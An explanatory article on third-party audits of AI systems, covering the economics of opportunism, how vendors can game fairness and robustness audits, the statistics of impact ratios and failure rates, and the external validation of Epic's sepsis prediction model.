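# Third-party audits of AI systems: does independent verification of fairness and robustness claims reduce opportunistic behaviour?

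## What is a third-party AI audit, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In a third-party audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an organisation that does not build, sell or use an AI system examines that system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. The criteria may concern fairness (whether outcomes differ between groups of people), robustness (how well the system keeps performing when its inputs change) or compliance with the law. Consultancies, public agencies, universities, newspapers and campaign groups carry out these audits, and the firm they examine is called the auditee.

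Governments and companies have proposed various schemes for third-party assessment of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, surveyed them in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026). Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would set up private "independent verification organisations" to certify models against specific claims, create a single testing body, require government approval before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies.

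### A claim the buyer cannot check

Aon, a large consulting firm, sells online tests that employers use to screen job applicants. On its website, Aon told employers that the tests were "bias-free" and had "no adverse impact", which in US employment practice means that no group passes at a markedly lower rate than another. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) compares Aon's marketing with its technical manual for gridChallenge, a game-based memory test. In the manual's study, Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, an employer who set the pass mark at the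 white average would pass half of the white applicants and about 32% of the Black applicants.

These allegations come from the ACLU, which also represents an applicant who took the tests. According to Legal Dive, Aon responded that its tools follow industry best practice and legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. The ACLU accepts that the effect on hiring depends on where the employer sets the pass mark and what other screening it uses.

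Whoever is right, the employer is legally responsible for discriminatory hiring but cannot easily check the test for bias before buying it. The manual had been available on Aon's Norwegian support site, but the ACLU says Aon disabled the link sometime after the ACLU filed discrimination charges. An employer could compare its own pass rates by group, but only after buying the test and using it to reject applicants, and a small firm hires too few people for the comparison to mean much.

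### Opportunism and hidden information

The economist Oliver Williamson called the exploitation of such a position opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". He defended the phrase against sociologists and fellow economists in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993). The guile matters more than the self-interest, because a seller who is merely self-interested drives a hard bargain but tells the truth when asked. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Organizations and Markets, quotes a 1985 passage in which Williamson described a world without guile as one where people's positions are "fully and candidly disclosed upon inquiry". Nobody in that world would need an auditor, because the employer could ask Aon for the score gaps and get them.

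Among firms that make or sell AI, opportunism commonly means overstating results, withholding bad ones, or easing off where nobody looks. The FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of overstatement, alleging that it had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias" and had falsely said it trained its software on millions of faces. The settlement bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. Withholding is harder to document because, when it succeeds, it leaves no evidence, and outsiders rarely see more than a missing manual. Easing off leaves even less evidence, as when a vendor tests a product thoroughly before launch but skips the tests on each later update.

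Williamson did not think that most firms behave this way most of the time. He saw safeguards as protecting a well-behaved majority from a determined minority. A false claim may also be an honest mistake, for example when a marketing department has not read the technical manual. The difference matters for auditing because a firm that has made an honest mistake has no reason to obstruct the auditor, whereas a firm that means to mislead will adapt to the auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose four levels of assurance for audits of the developers of the most capable AI. Only at the highest level can the auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

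Opportunism depends on an information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows facts about quality that the other cannot observe. Before a sale, the asymmetry produces adverse selection, in which bad products mix with good ones or drive them out because buyers cannot tell them apart. George Akerlof explained this with the example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In a dollar version of his example, cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the better cars leave the market and the average falls again. The same thing happens at every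 price, so the market disappears.

Suppose two vendors sell hiring software. One pays for careful testing on disabled applicants and delays its launch to fix the problems it finds, while the other just writes "fair for all" on its website. Employers read much the same claims from both, so they see no reason to pay the careful vendor's higher price. Brundage and colleagues make the same argument about frontier developers, where less cautious companies can match a responsible rival's claims while spending less. As Akerlof pointed out, the loss from dishonest dealing includes the honest business it drives away as well as what the cheated buyer loses.

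Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, and licences or certificates as market remedies. Brand names work because a disappointed customer can stop buying. This remedy is weak for a hiring test, since the person wronged is a rejected applicant, who is not the customer and seldom learns the reason. Certification, which includes third-party audits, looks more promising. But Akerlof added two cautions about schools and trading houses that apply equally to auditors. Certifiers must be credible, and institutions that vouch for quality can gain power "with ill consequences of their own".

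After the sale, the problem becomes moral hazard, in which a party takes less care because others cannot observe its effort. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system and the vendor promises to watch for any decline in accuracy, but the hospital cannot see whether it does. Holmstrom (1979), in a founding paper on the subject, explained that the problem arises because people cannot write a contract on actions they cannot observe. The natural remedy is to spend money on monitoring, but complete monitoring is usually impossible or too expensive, so the parties rely on imperfect signals of effort, such as an audit report. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI developers to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They suggest that a developer expecting outside review may invest in precautions sooner. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how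 likely the developer is to be caught neglecting them and how serious the consequences would be.

### Kinds of audit

Audits are usually classified by who conducts them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares AI auditing with auditing in finance, health and other fields, gives the standard terms. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as Aon did in its manual. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, typically checks that a supplier has kept to its contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is at least ostensibly independent of both the supplier and the customer.

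That last category covers very different relations between auditor and auditee. Often the auditee commissions the audit. HireVue, which sells interviewing software, hired the consultancy ORCAA and controlled the scope of its work. The audit covered the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. In other cases the law requires an audit, as in New York City for some hiring tools and in the European Union for the largest online platforms. A legal requirement does not by itself make the auditor independent. Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the platform law counted auditors as independent even though the platform chose and paid them.

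In adversarial audits, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine a system without the auditee's consent. They choose their own question and publish what they like, but they work from outside the organisation and at some legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic papers along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or new regulation.

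The terms for different kinds of AI audit are not settled. Raji and colleagues observe that work by journalists and academics is not conventionally counted as auditing. Birhane and colleagues do count it and call it "external", and they call any auditor with a contract with the auditee "internal", including the independent auditors that European law requires. A consultancy such as ORCAA is therefore an internal auditor in their scheme but a third party in Raji and colleagues' scheme. Both a consultancy and a newspaper can carry out a third-party audit, because neither builds, sells or uses the system, but only the consultancy has a contract with the auditee.

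People also use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. Evaluation measures or describes a system's properties, such as how often gridChallenge passes applicants from each group. Verification confirms or refutes one specific claim, such as "no adverse impact". An audit is a larger, systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard. It normally includes evaluation, verification or both. A benchmark score alone is not an audit, even if independent people ran the benchmark.

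### From criteria to consequence

An audit runs through six steps: criteria, access, evidence, opinion, publication and consequence. Each gives a firm with something to hide a different opening.

The auditor first needs criteria precise enough that a system can clearly fail them. "Is there bias?" is too vague to answer, so Raji and colleagues suggest asking instead whether, for example, an advertising platform breaks a specific provision of the Fair Housing Act. An opportunistic company will steer the choice of criteria towards tests it expects to pass. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions for its own audit, which its auditors called a "cooperative audit". A narrow question can also leave out a lot. The ACLU's main complaint about ADEPT-15, Aon's personality test, is that it disadvantages autistic people and people with depression or anxiety. An audit limited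 to race and sex would not examine this.

The next issue is access, meaning which documents, data and systems the auditor may see. The auditee can choose what to show. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Its author found that the audits had missed several major violations, and blamed managers who screened the information and interviews beforehand.

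Auditors need to test a system to gather evidence, and the auditee can prepare for the test. Across 205 hospitals in England, patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. An AI vendor has subtler options, because settings that look technical, such as the pass mark, can decide the result. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group's pass rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's. If the pass mark for gridChallenge is set at the average white score, Black applicants pass at about 63% of the white rate, which clearly fails the rule. If the pass mark is lowered so that 90% of white applicants pass, about 79% of Black applicants also pass, and the ratio rises to 88% for the same test and applicants. A vendor could report only the figures for the lower pass mark without saying anything false.

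The auditor then forms an opinion based on the evidence. Auditors can also be tempted to act opportunistically at this step, because those who hope for next year's contract have a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favour.

The audited company can also filter the findings at publication. HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Other vendors may insist on reviewing a report before it is published, or hire several auditors and release only the most favourable report. Outsiders who see only what a company releases cannot tell whether bad findings were softened or withheld, a complaint Brundage and colleagues make about AI developers today.

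In the last step, somebody has to act on the report. The firm can repair the system, buyers can go elsewhere, or a regulator can impose a penalty. An auditee can ignore a finding that has no consequences for it, and those consequences can change for reasons that have little to do with auditing. In September 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its field offices to close, within about two weeks, every investigation of a charge of disparate impact, meaning discrimination through unequal results without proof of intent. The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), reports that the agency gave complainants with no other kind of claim a letter permitting them to sue for themselves. A firm whose audit finds unequal pass rates is now less likely to face action from that agency, though a private lawsuit remains possible.

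Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be functionally no different from a first-party one when the audited organisation selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

### Discipline or cover

The first of two competing hypotheses is that audits discipline firms. Vendors who expect an outside check will make more modest claims and test their systems more, and buyers who can tell which vendors are careful will favour them. If this is right, audited systems should improve on the points the auditor examined, false claims should become rarer, and firms with bad audit results should lose business or change their practices.

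The second hypothesis is that audits mainly give firms cover. A firm takes an audit it knows it will pass and advertises the result as evidence that its system is sound overall, a practice critics call audit-washing. Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a method it attributed to the ACLU, while its legal troubles concerned where it had obtained its photographs of faces. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and thinks New York City's audit law is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. If this hypothesis holds, published audits should be favourable, firms with bad results should avoid audits or keep quiet about them, and trust should rise whether or not the systems improve.

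The same audit can do both. A vendor that expects an auditor to compute pass rates for women, but not to check how it treats autistic applicants, may fix only the pass rates.

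## What can an auditor verify about fairness?

An auditor can test the claim that a hiring tool is "fair" only after someone specifies a metric to compare across groups, a population to measure (such as everyone who applied to one employer last year), and a threshold for how large a gap counts as failure.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit, which compares a tool's outcomes across groups. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the metric, called the impact ratio, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.80.

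The rule is looser about which population an audit covers. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that the data need not come from New York or from the past year. The choice of population can determine the result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, an impact ratio of about 0.93. In shortlisting, however, the ratio between the sexes was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

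New York sets no threshold, so auditors usually borrow the four-fifths rule from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded in June that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil-rights law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. An auditor can still compare a ratio with the rule's 0.8 threshold, but should present that threshold as a convention.

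### When definitions of fairness conflict

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool's predictions were correct, but other metrics do. Equal error rates require the tool to reject the same share of good applicants in each group (the false negative rate) and recommend the same share of poor ones (the false positive rate). Calibration requires scores to match actual success rates in every group. For example, about 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of success should succeed, whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity, a related criterion, requires only that the same share of recommended applicants succeeds in each group.

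Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once. The paper examined COMPAS, software that scores how likely a US defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at most cut-offs, but that its false positive and false negative rates both differed between the two groups. The criteria conflict whenever groups differ in their base rates, here the share of each group who reoffend. An imperfect tool with predictive parity must then have unequal false positive or false negative rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar impossibility theorem for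 calibrated scores, with exceptions only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 500 in group A would do it well but only 300 in group B would. Two hiring tools treat group A identically but differ in how they treat group B.

| | Group A, either tool | Group B, first tool | Group B, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the tool recommends | 500 | 300 | 380 |
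| Good workers among them | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| Share of recommended people who succeed | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The link between these rows is an identity. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of recommended people who succeed and *m* the false negative rate, then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

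If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rate must also differ, unless the tool never recommends a poor applicant.

The vendor of the first tool can truthfully advertise that its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and the vendor of the second can truthfully advertise equal error rates, yet both tools fail the four-fifths rule. A firm can therefore mislead without falsifying anything, by calculating every metric and publishing the flattering one. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention a related risk called "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that produces the best-looking figures.

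A firm that reports a convenient metric may still be acting in good faith. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* argues that predictive parity tends to matter more to decision-makers, and error rates more to applicants. An auditor cannot determine by calculation which of them should prevail. The auditor can check whether the firm's stated metric is accurate and whether the firm chose it before seeing the results, and can publish the other metrics beside it.

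The theorem does not justify every gap, either. If the base rates in the example were 50% and 48%, the first tool's false positive rates would be 20% and about 18.5%. An auditor who knows the base rates can calculate how large a gap they make unavoidable and ask the firm to explain the rest. In hiring, base rates are mostly guesswork because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. For Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, the practical appeal of the impact ratio is that an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have been good at the job.

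### How many applicants are enough?

An impact ratio comes from a limited number of applicants, and some of any gap may be luck. Take selection rates of 0.40 and 0.50, which give a ratio of 0.80. The usual way to put a margin around a ratio of two rates is to work with its logarithm. With *n* applicants in each group and selection rates *a* and *b*, the standard error of that logarithm is:

√[(1 − *a*)/(*na*) + (1 − *b*)/(*nb*)]

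For 100 applicants per group, the standard error is 0.158. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.09.

| Applicants per group | 95% interval | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.09 | Very little: the data fit equal treatment and also fit a severe disparity |
| 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.88 | The selection rates differ, but the ratio may lie on either side of 0.8 |
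| 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.83 | The selection rates differ and the ratio is close to 0.8, though still possibly on either side |

More data would narrow the last interval further, but a tool whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 would never clearly pass or fail. Tools with ratios further from 0.80 are easier to judge. If the favoured group's selection rate is 50% and each group has 1,000 applicants, the whole interval lies below 0.80 when the observed ratio is about 0.72 or lower, and above 0.80 when it is about 0.88 or higher. With 100 applicants per group and the same selection rate, a tool clearly fails only if it selects at most 27 applicants from the other group, against 50 from the favoured group. It cannot clearly pass, because even 50 selections from each group give an interval from 0.76 to 1.32.

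With small samples, the verdict depends on what the auditor assumes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof. The tool with 100 applicants per group passes if the auditor presumes that it meets the four-fifths rule until the data show otherwise, but fails if the firm has to prove that it does. The first presumption gives firms a reason to keep little data or to split it by job and year, while the second would fail many small employers whose tools are fair. New York's rule avoids the choice because it requires ratios without confidence intervals and sets no pass mark.

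Small groups make the problem worse. In an example in DCWP's rule, a hypothetical tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 52.2% of white men. The women's impact ratio is 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8, and selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also omit this ratio, because the 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants. The rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

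Chance can also make an honest firm look bad, particularly when the auditor compares many groups. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and advances half of all applicants, with 100 applicants from each of seven racial and ethnic groups. Some groups will do better than others by luck, and because each group is compared with the best one, the lowest impact ratio will typically be about 0.76. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of bias in AI agents' decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) admit to a similar mistake in an earlier draft. They had divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two runs of the same model, got about 2.4, and took this for a substantial disparity. They later proved that chance alone produces about 2.25.

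### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Of the 116 New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked this information for some of the people assessed. Under the city's rule, the auditor leaves these people out of the ratios and reports how many were excluded. Gerchick and colleagues show how much the missing answers could change the result.

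Suppose 100 applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected 40 of them, and another 50 applicants gave no answer. If *k* of those 50 belong to the group and the tool selected *j* of the *k*, the group's true selection rate is (40 + *j*)/(100 + *k*). The rate is lowest if all 50 belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them, which gives 40/150, or 0.27. It is highest if all 50 belong to the group and the tool selected every one, which gives 90/150, or 0.60. In general:

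selected/(applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing)/(applied + missing)

If the other group's rate stays at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20, where a ratio above 1 means this group now has the higher selection rate. A larger sample would not change these bounds if the same share of applicants were silent.

Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. If 25 of the 50 belong to each of two equal-sized groups, the range narrows to 0.32 to 0.52. If all the missing applicants came from one group, 70% of the published impact ratios the researchers could check could actually be below 0.8. If the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure is 28%.

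The employer may not know the race of the 50 applicants who did not state it, but it knows how many of them the tool selected, and an auditor can use that number to do better than either assumption. If the tool selected 20 of them, the group's selection rate must be between 40/130 (0.31) and 60/120 (0.50). The New York rule does not require audits to report selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it. Without those rates, an employer that makes the demographic questions easy to skip gets a less informative audit, and readers cannot tell whether the employer intended this.

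Another option is to guess the missing answers, for instance from names. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), New York's regulator does not allow this, with a possible exception for test data. The framework's own criteria require evidence of how any such data were inferred and why the method was appropriate. An auditor can also test a system with invented applicants. Morla and colleagues gave AI models sets of made-up profiles that were identical except for the name, which they changed to suggest a different race and gender. Such a test has no missing data, but names also suggest social class, and the results describe invented applicants rather than the employer's real ones.

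*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine items that an audit should disclose when it compares several ways of reducing a model's bias and recommends one. The audit should list every method the auditor considered, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that give identical predictions. To help readers judge the result, it should also report how much the result changes when the auditor repeats the analysis with a different random seed, how many people lack labels such as race or sex, and whether some groups lack them more often than others. Finally, it should give the gaps between groups that combine traits, such as Black women and white men, along with the accuracy for the worst-served group and which group that is.

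Tomar tested the need for these items on US census survey data by hiding race and sex labels from the methods that used them. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it also changed in 53.8% of comparisons between two runs with complete labels, partly because each run drew a different sample of people. The first figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of missing labels by including ordinary instability. The experiment provides little evidence about impact ratios because Tomar always kept the complete labels for measuring outcomes.

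The items about trade-offs address a different way to mislead. One method in Tomar's test narrowed the gap in error rates between groups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but it also lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points. An audit that published only the gap would report an improvement, even though the model had become worse for nearly everyone.

### Scores without a pass mark

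Many hiring tools produce a score and leave the employer to decide who passes. For these tools, New York's rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object that this amounts to assuming every employer passes half its applicants. They work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, but readers can check the argument themselves.

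If scores on Aon's gridChallenge test again follow bell curves and equal numbers of Black and white applicants take it, the above-median metric gives an impact ratio of about 0.68. If an employer set the pass mark so high that only 10% of white applicants passed, about 4% of Black applicants would pass, a ratio of 0.39.

The metric can also miss a disparity completely. In one of Filippi and colleagues' constructed examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 1% of the group with the narrower spread would reach a pass mark of 64, compared with 16% of the other group.

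Filippi and colleagues then looked at real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a pass mark of 50 out of 100. They compared each model's results by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In 16, the above-median metric and the real pass mark agreed about which groups had ratios below 0.8. In three of the other four, the above-median metric missed a disparity that appeared at the real pass mark. For one model, the ratio for people of two or more races was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark. The metric is therefore a rough guide, and its errors mostly favoured the vendor.

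Filippi and colleagues suggest two alternatives that cover every possible pass mark. One is the average impact ratio, and the other is the share of pass marks at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For candidates of two or more races, the average was 0.83, which is above 0.8 and so would not have flagged a problem. The share did flag one, because it was 65% and the suggested minimum is 80%. Both alternatives give weight to pass marks that employers might never use, and Filippi and colleagues agree that an auditor who knows the real pass mark should use it. When a vendor commissions one audit for all its customers, the auditor can seldom do this, because each customer sets its own pass mark.

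### What outcome figures leave out

An impact ratio does not show whether a hiring tool is valid, meaning that it measures something the job requires. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every group, given enough applicants. A test of heavy lifting may select far fewer women than men and still be a sensible test for a job that consists of heavy lifting, and the Uniform Guidelines describe how an employer can show that such a test is related to the job. To check validity, an auditor has to compare scores with later performance at work, and performance records exist only for the people the employer hired.

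The figures also cover only the tool's output. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who audit hiring systems for the company Eticas, report that technical choices before the model runs and human decisions afterwards can significantly change who gets the job. One recruiter might interview everyone the tool recommends, while a recruiter at another firm interviews only the first five. The same audited tool would then lead to different hiring results at the two firms, and its published impact ratio might not match the results at either.

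Finally, an auditor can compare only the groups that the data identify. New York's rule covers sex, race and ethnicity, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only these, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age. A tool that advances half of all men and half of all women has an impact ratio of 1.00 by sex, even if it advances 70% of younger women and 30% of older women. Gender Shades could show that commercial face-analysis software made most of its errors on darker-skinned women only because the photographs had been labelled by skin type as well as sex. Employers rarely have comparable records on disability, and applicants have good reason not to volunteer the information. If no applicants say whether they are disabled, the formula for missing data gives a range of 0 to 1 for the selection rate of disabled applicants, which includes every possible value.

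## What can an auditor verify about robustness?

A robust system has to cope with both natural and deliberate changes. Natural change happens when a hospital installs a model built on other hospitals' patients, when new kinds of customers start using a chatbot, or when the population slowly moves away from the training data, which engineers call drift. Change is deliberate when, for example, a fraudster alters a few pixels of a forged document until the checking software accepts it. Under natural change, the important measure is how often the system fails on the inputs it will really receive. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failure and sends only those, so even a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection if such inputs are easy to find.

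An auditor can refute a robustness claim more easily than confirm it. If a vendor claims that its software never accepts a forgery, a single accepted forgery refutes the claim, but rejected forgeries, however many, support it only for the kinds of forgery the auditor tried.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests and the system passes them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

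(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes all 3,000 tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure among the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%, and lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without a failure.

The rule fails if the tests are not independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 documents in 30 lightly edited copies each, and all copies of a document pass or fail together, the auditor effectively has only 100 tests and the limit is 3%. The auditor also has to know about every run. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so a vendor that runs 20 separate batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the auditor.

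Above all, the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Standard tests often stay close to the training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) criticises LIBERO, a common test for robot-control models, for this and adds controlled changes to it, some made before the robot starts and others while it is working. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradual changes such as increasing snow, found that the ranking of models depends on the type of change. A survey of AI governance, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), concludes that improvement under one type of change does not reliably carry over to others. An auditor can therefore verify that a classifier loses less than five percentage points of accuracy in a stated amount of snow, but not that it is "robust" in general.

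### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells many US hospitals their health-record software, which includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

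University of Michigan researchers Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Michigan is an Epic customer, so this was a customer's check rather than a third-party audit, but the researchers had the patient records that an outside auditor would need.

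Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, since a warning is of little use by then. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. As with fairness metrics, a firm can report an accurate number that measures something other than what the buyer wants to know.

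The comparison therefore changes both the hospital and the definition of success. A study of nine hospitals gives cleaner evidence about natural change. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at others.

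Epic objected to the Michigan study, telling Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic complained, in correspondence quoted in Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had ignored two published studies of the model. The objection about the threshold is weak, because the AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, because testing the model untuned cannot refute a claim about how it performs after tuning.

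Drift was a separate concern. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT that found the model's predictive value had dropped significantly over time.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that work began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). If so, the study did not prompt the redesign but may have influenced it.

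*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Singh also worked on that study.

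| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, second version | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The outsiders' results were mostly lower, but that alone does not show that Epic exaggerated. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, while the third, of adults aged 65 or over, found 0.82. Epic replied that the pooled studies mostly concern its first-generation models, as TechTarget reported in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair defence of the new sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one as of August 2025.

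The second version's good AUROC also has limits. All four health systems had tuned the model, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not assess it untuned. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. The threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from a score of 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. At Michigan, the analysis left out 30% of sepsis cases because they arose in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for such patients.

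Another outside evaluation got different results depending on whether it judged patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. Judging each patient by the highest relevant score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

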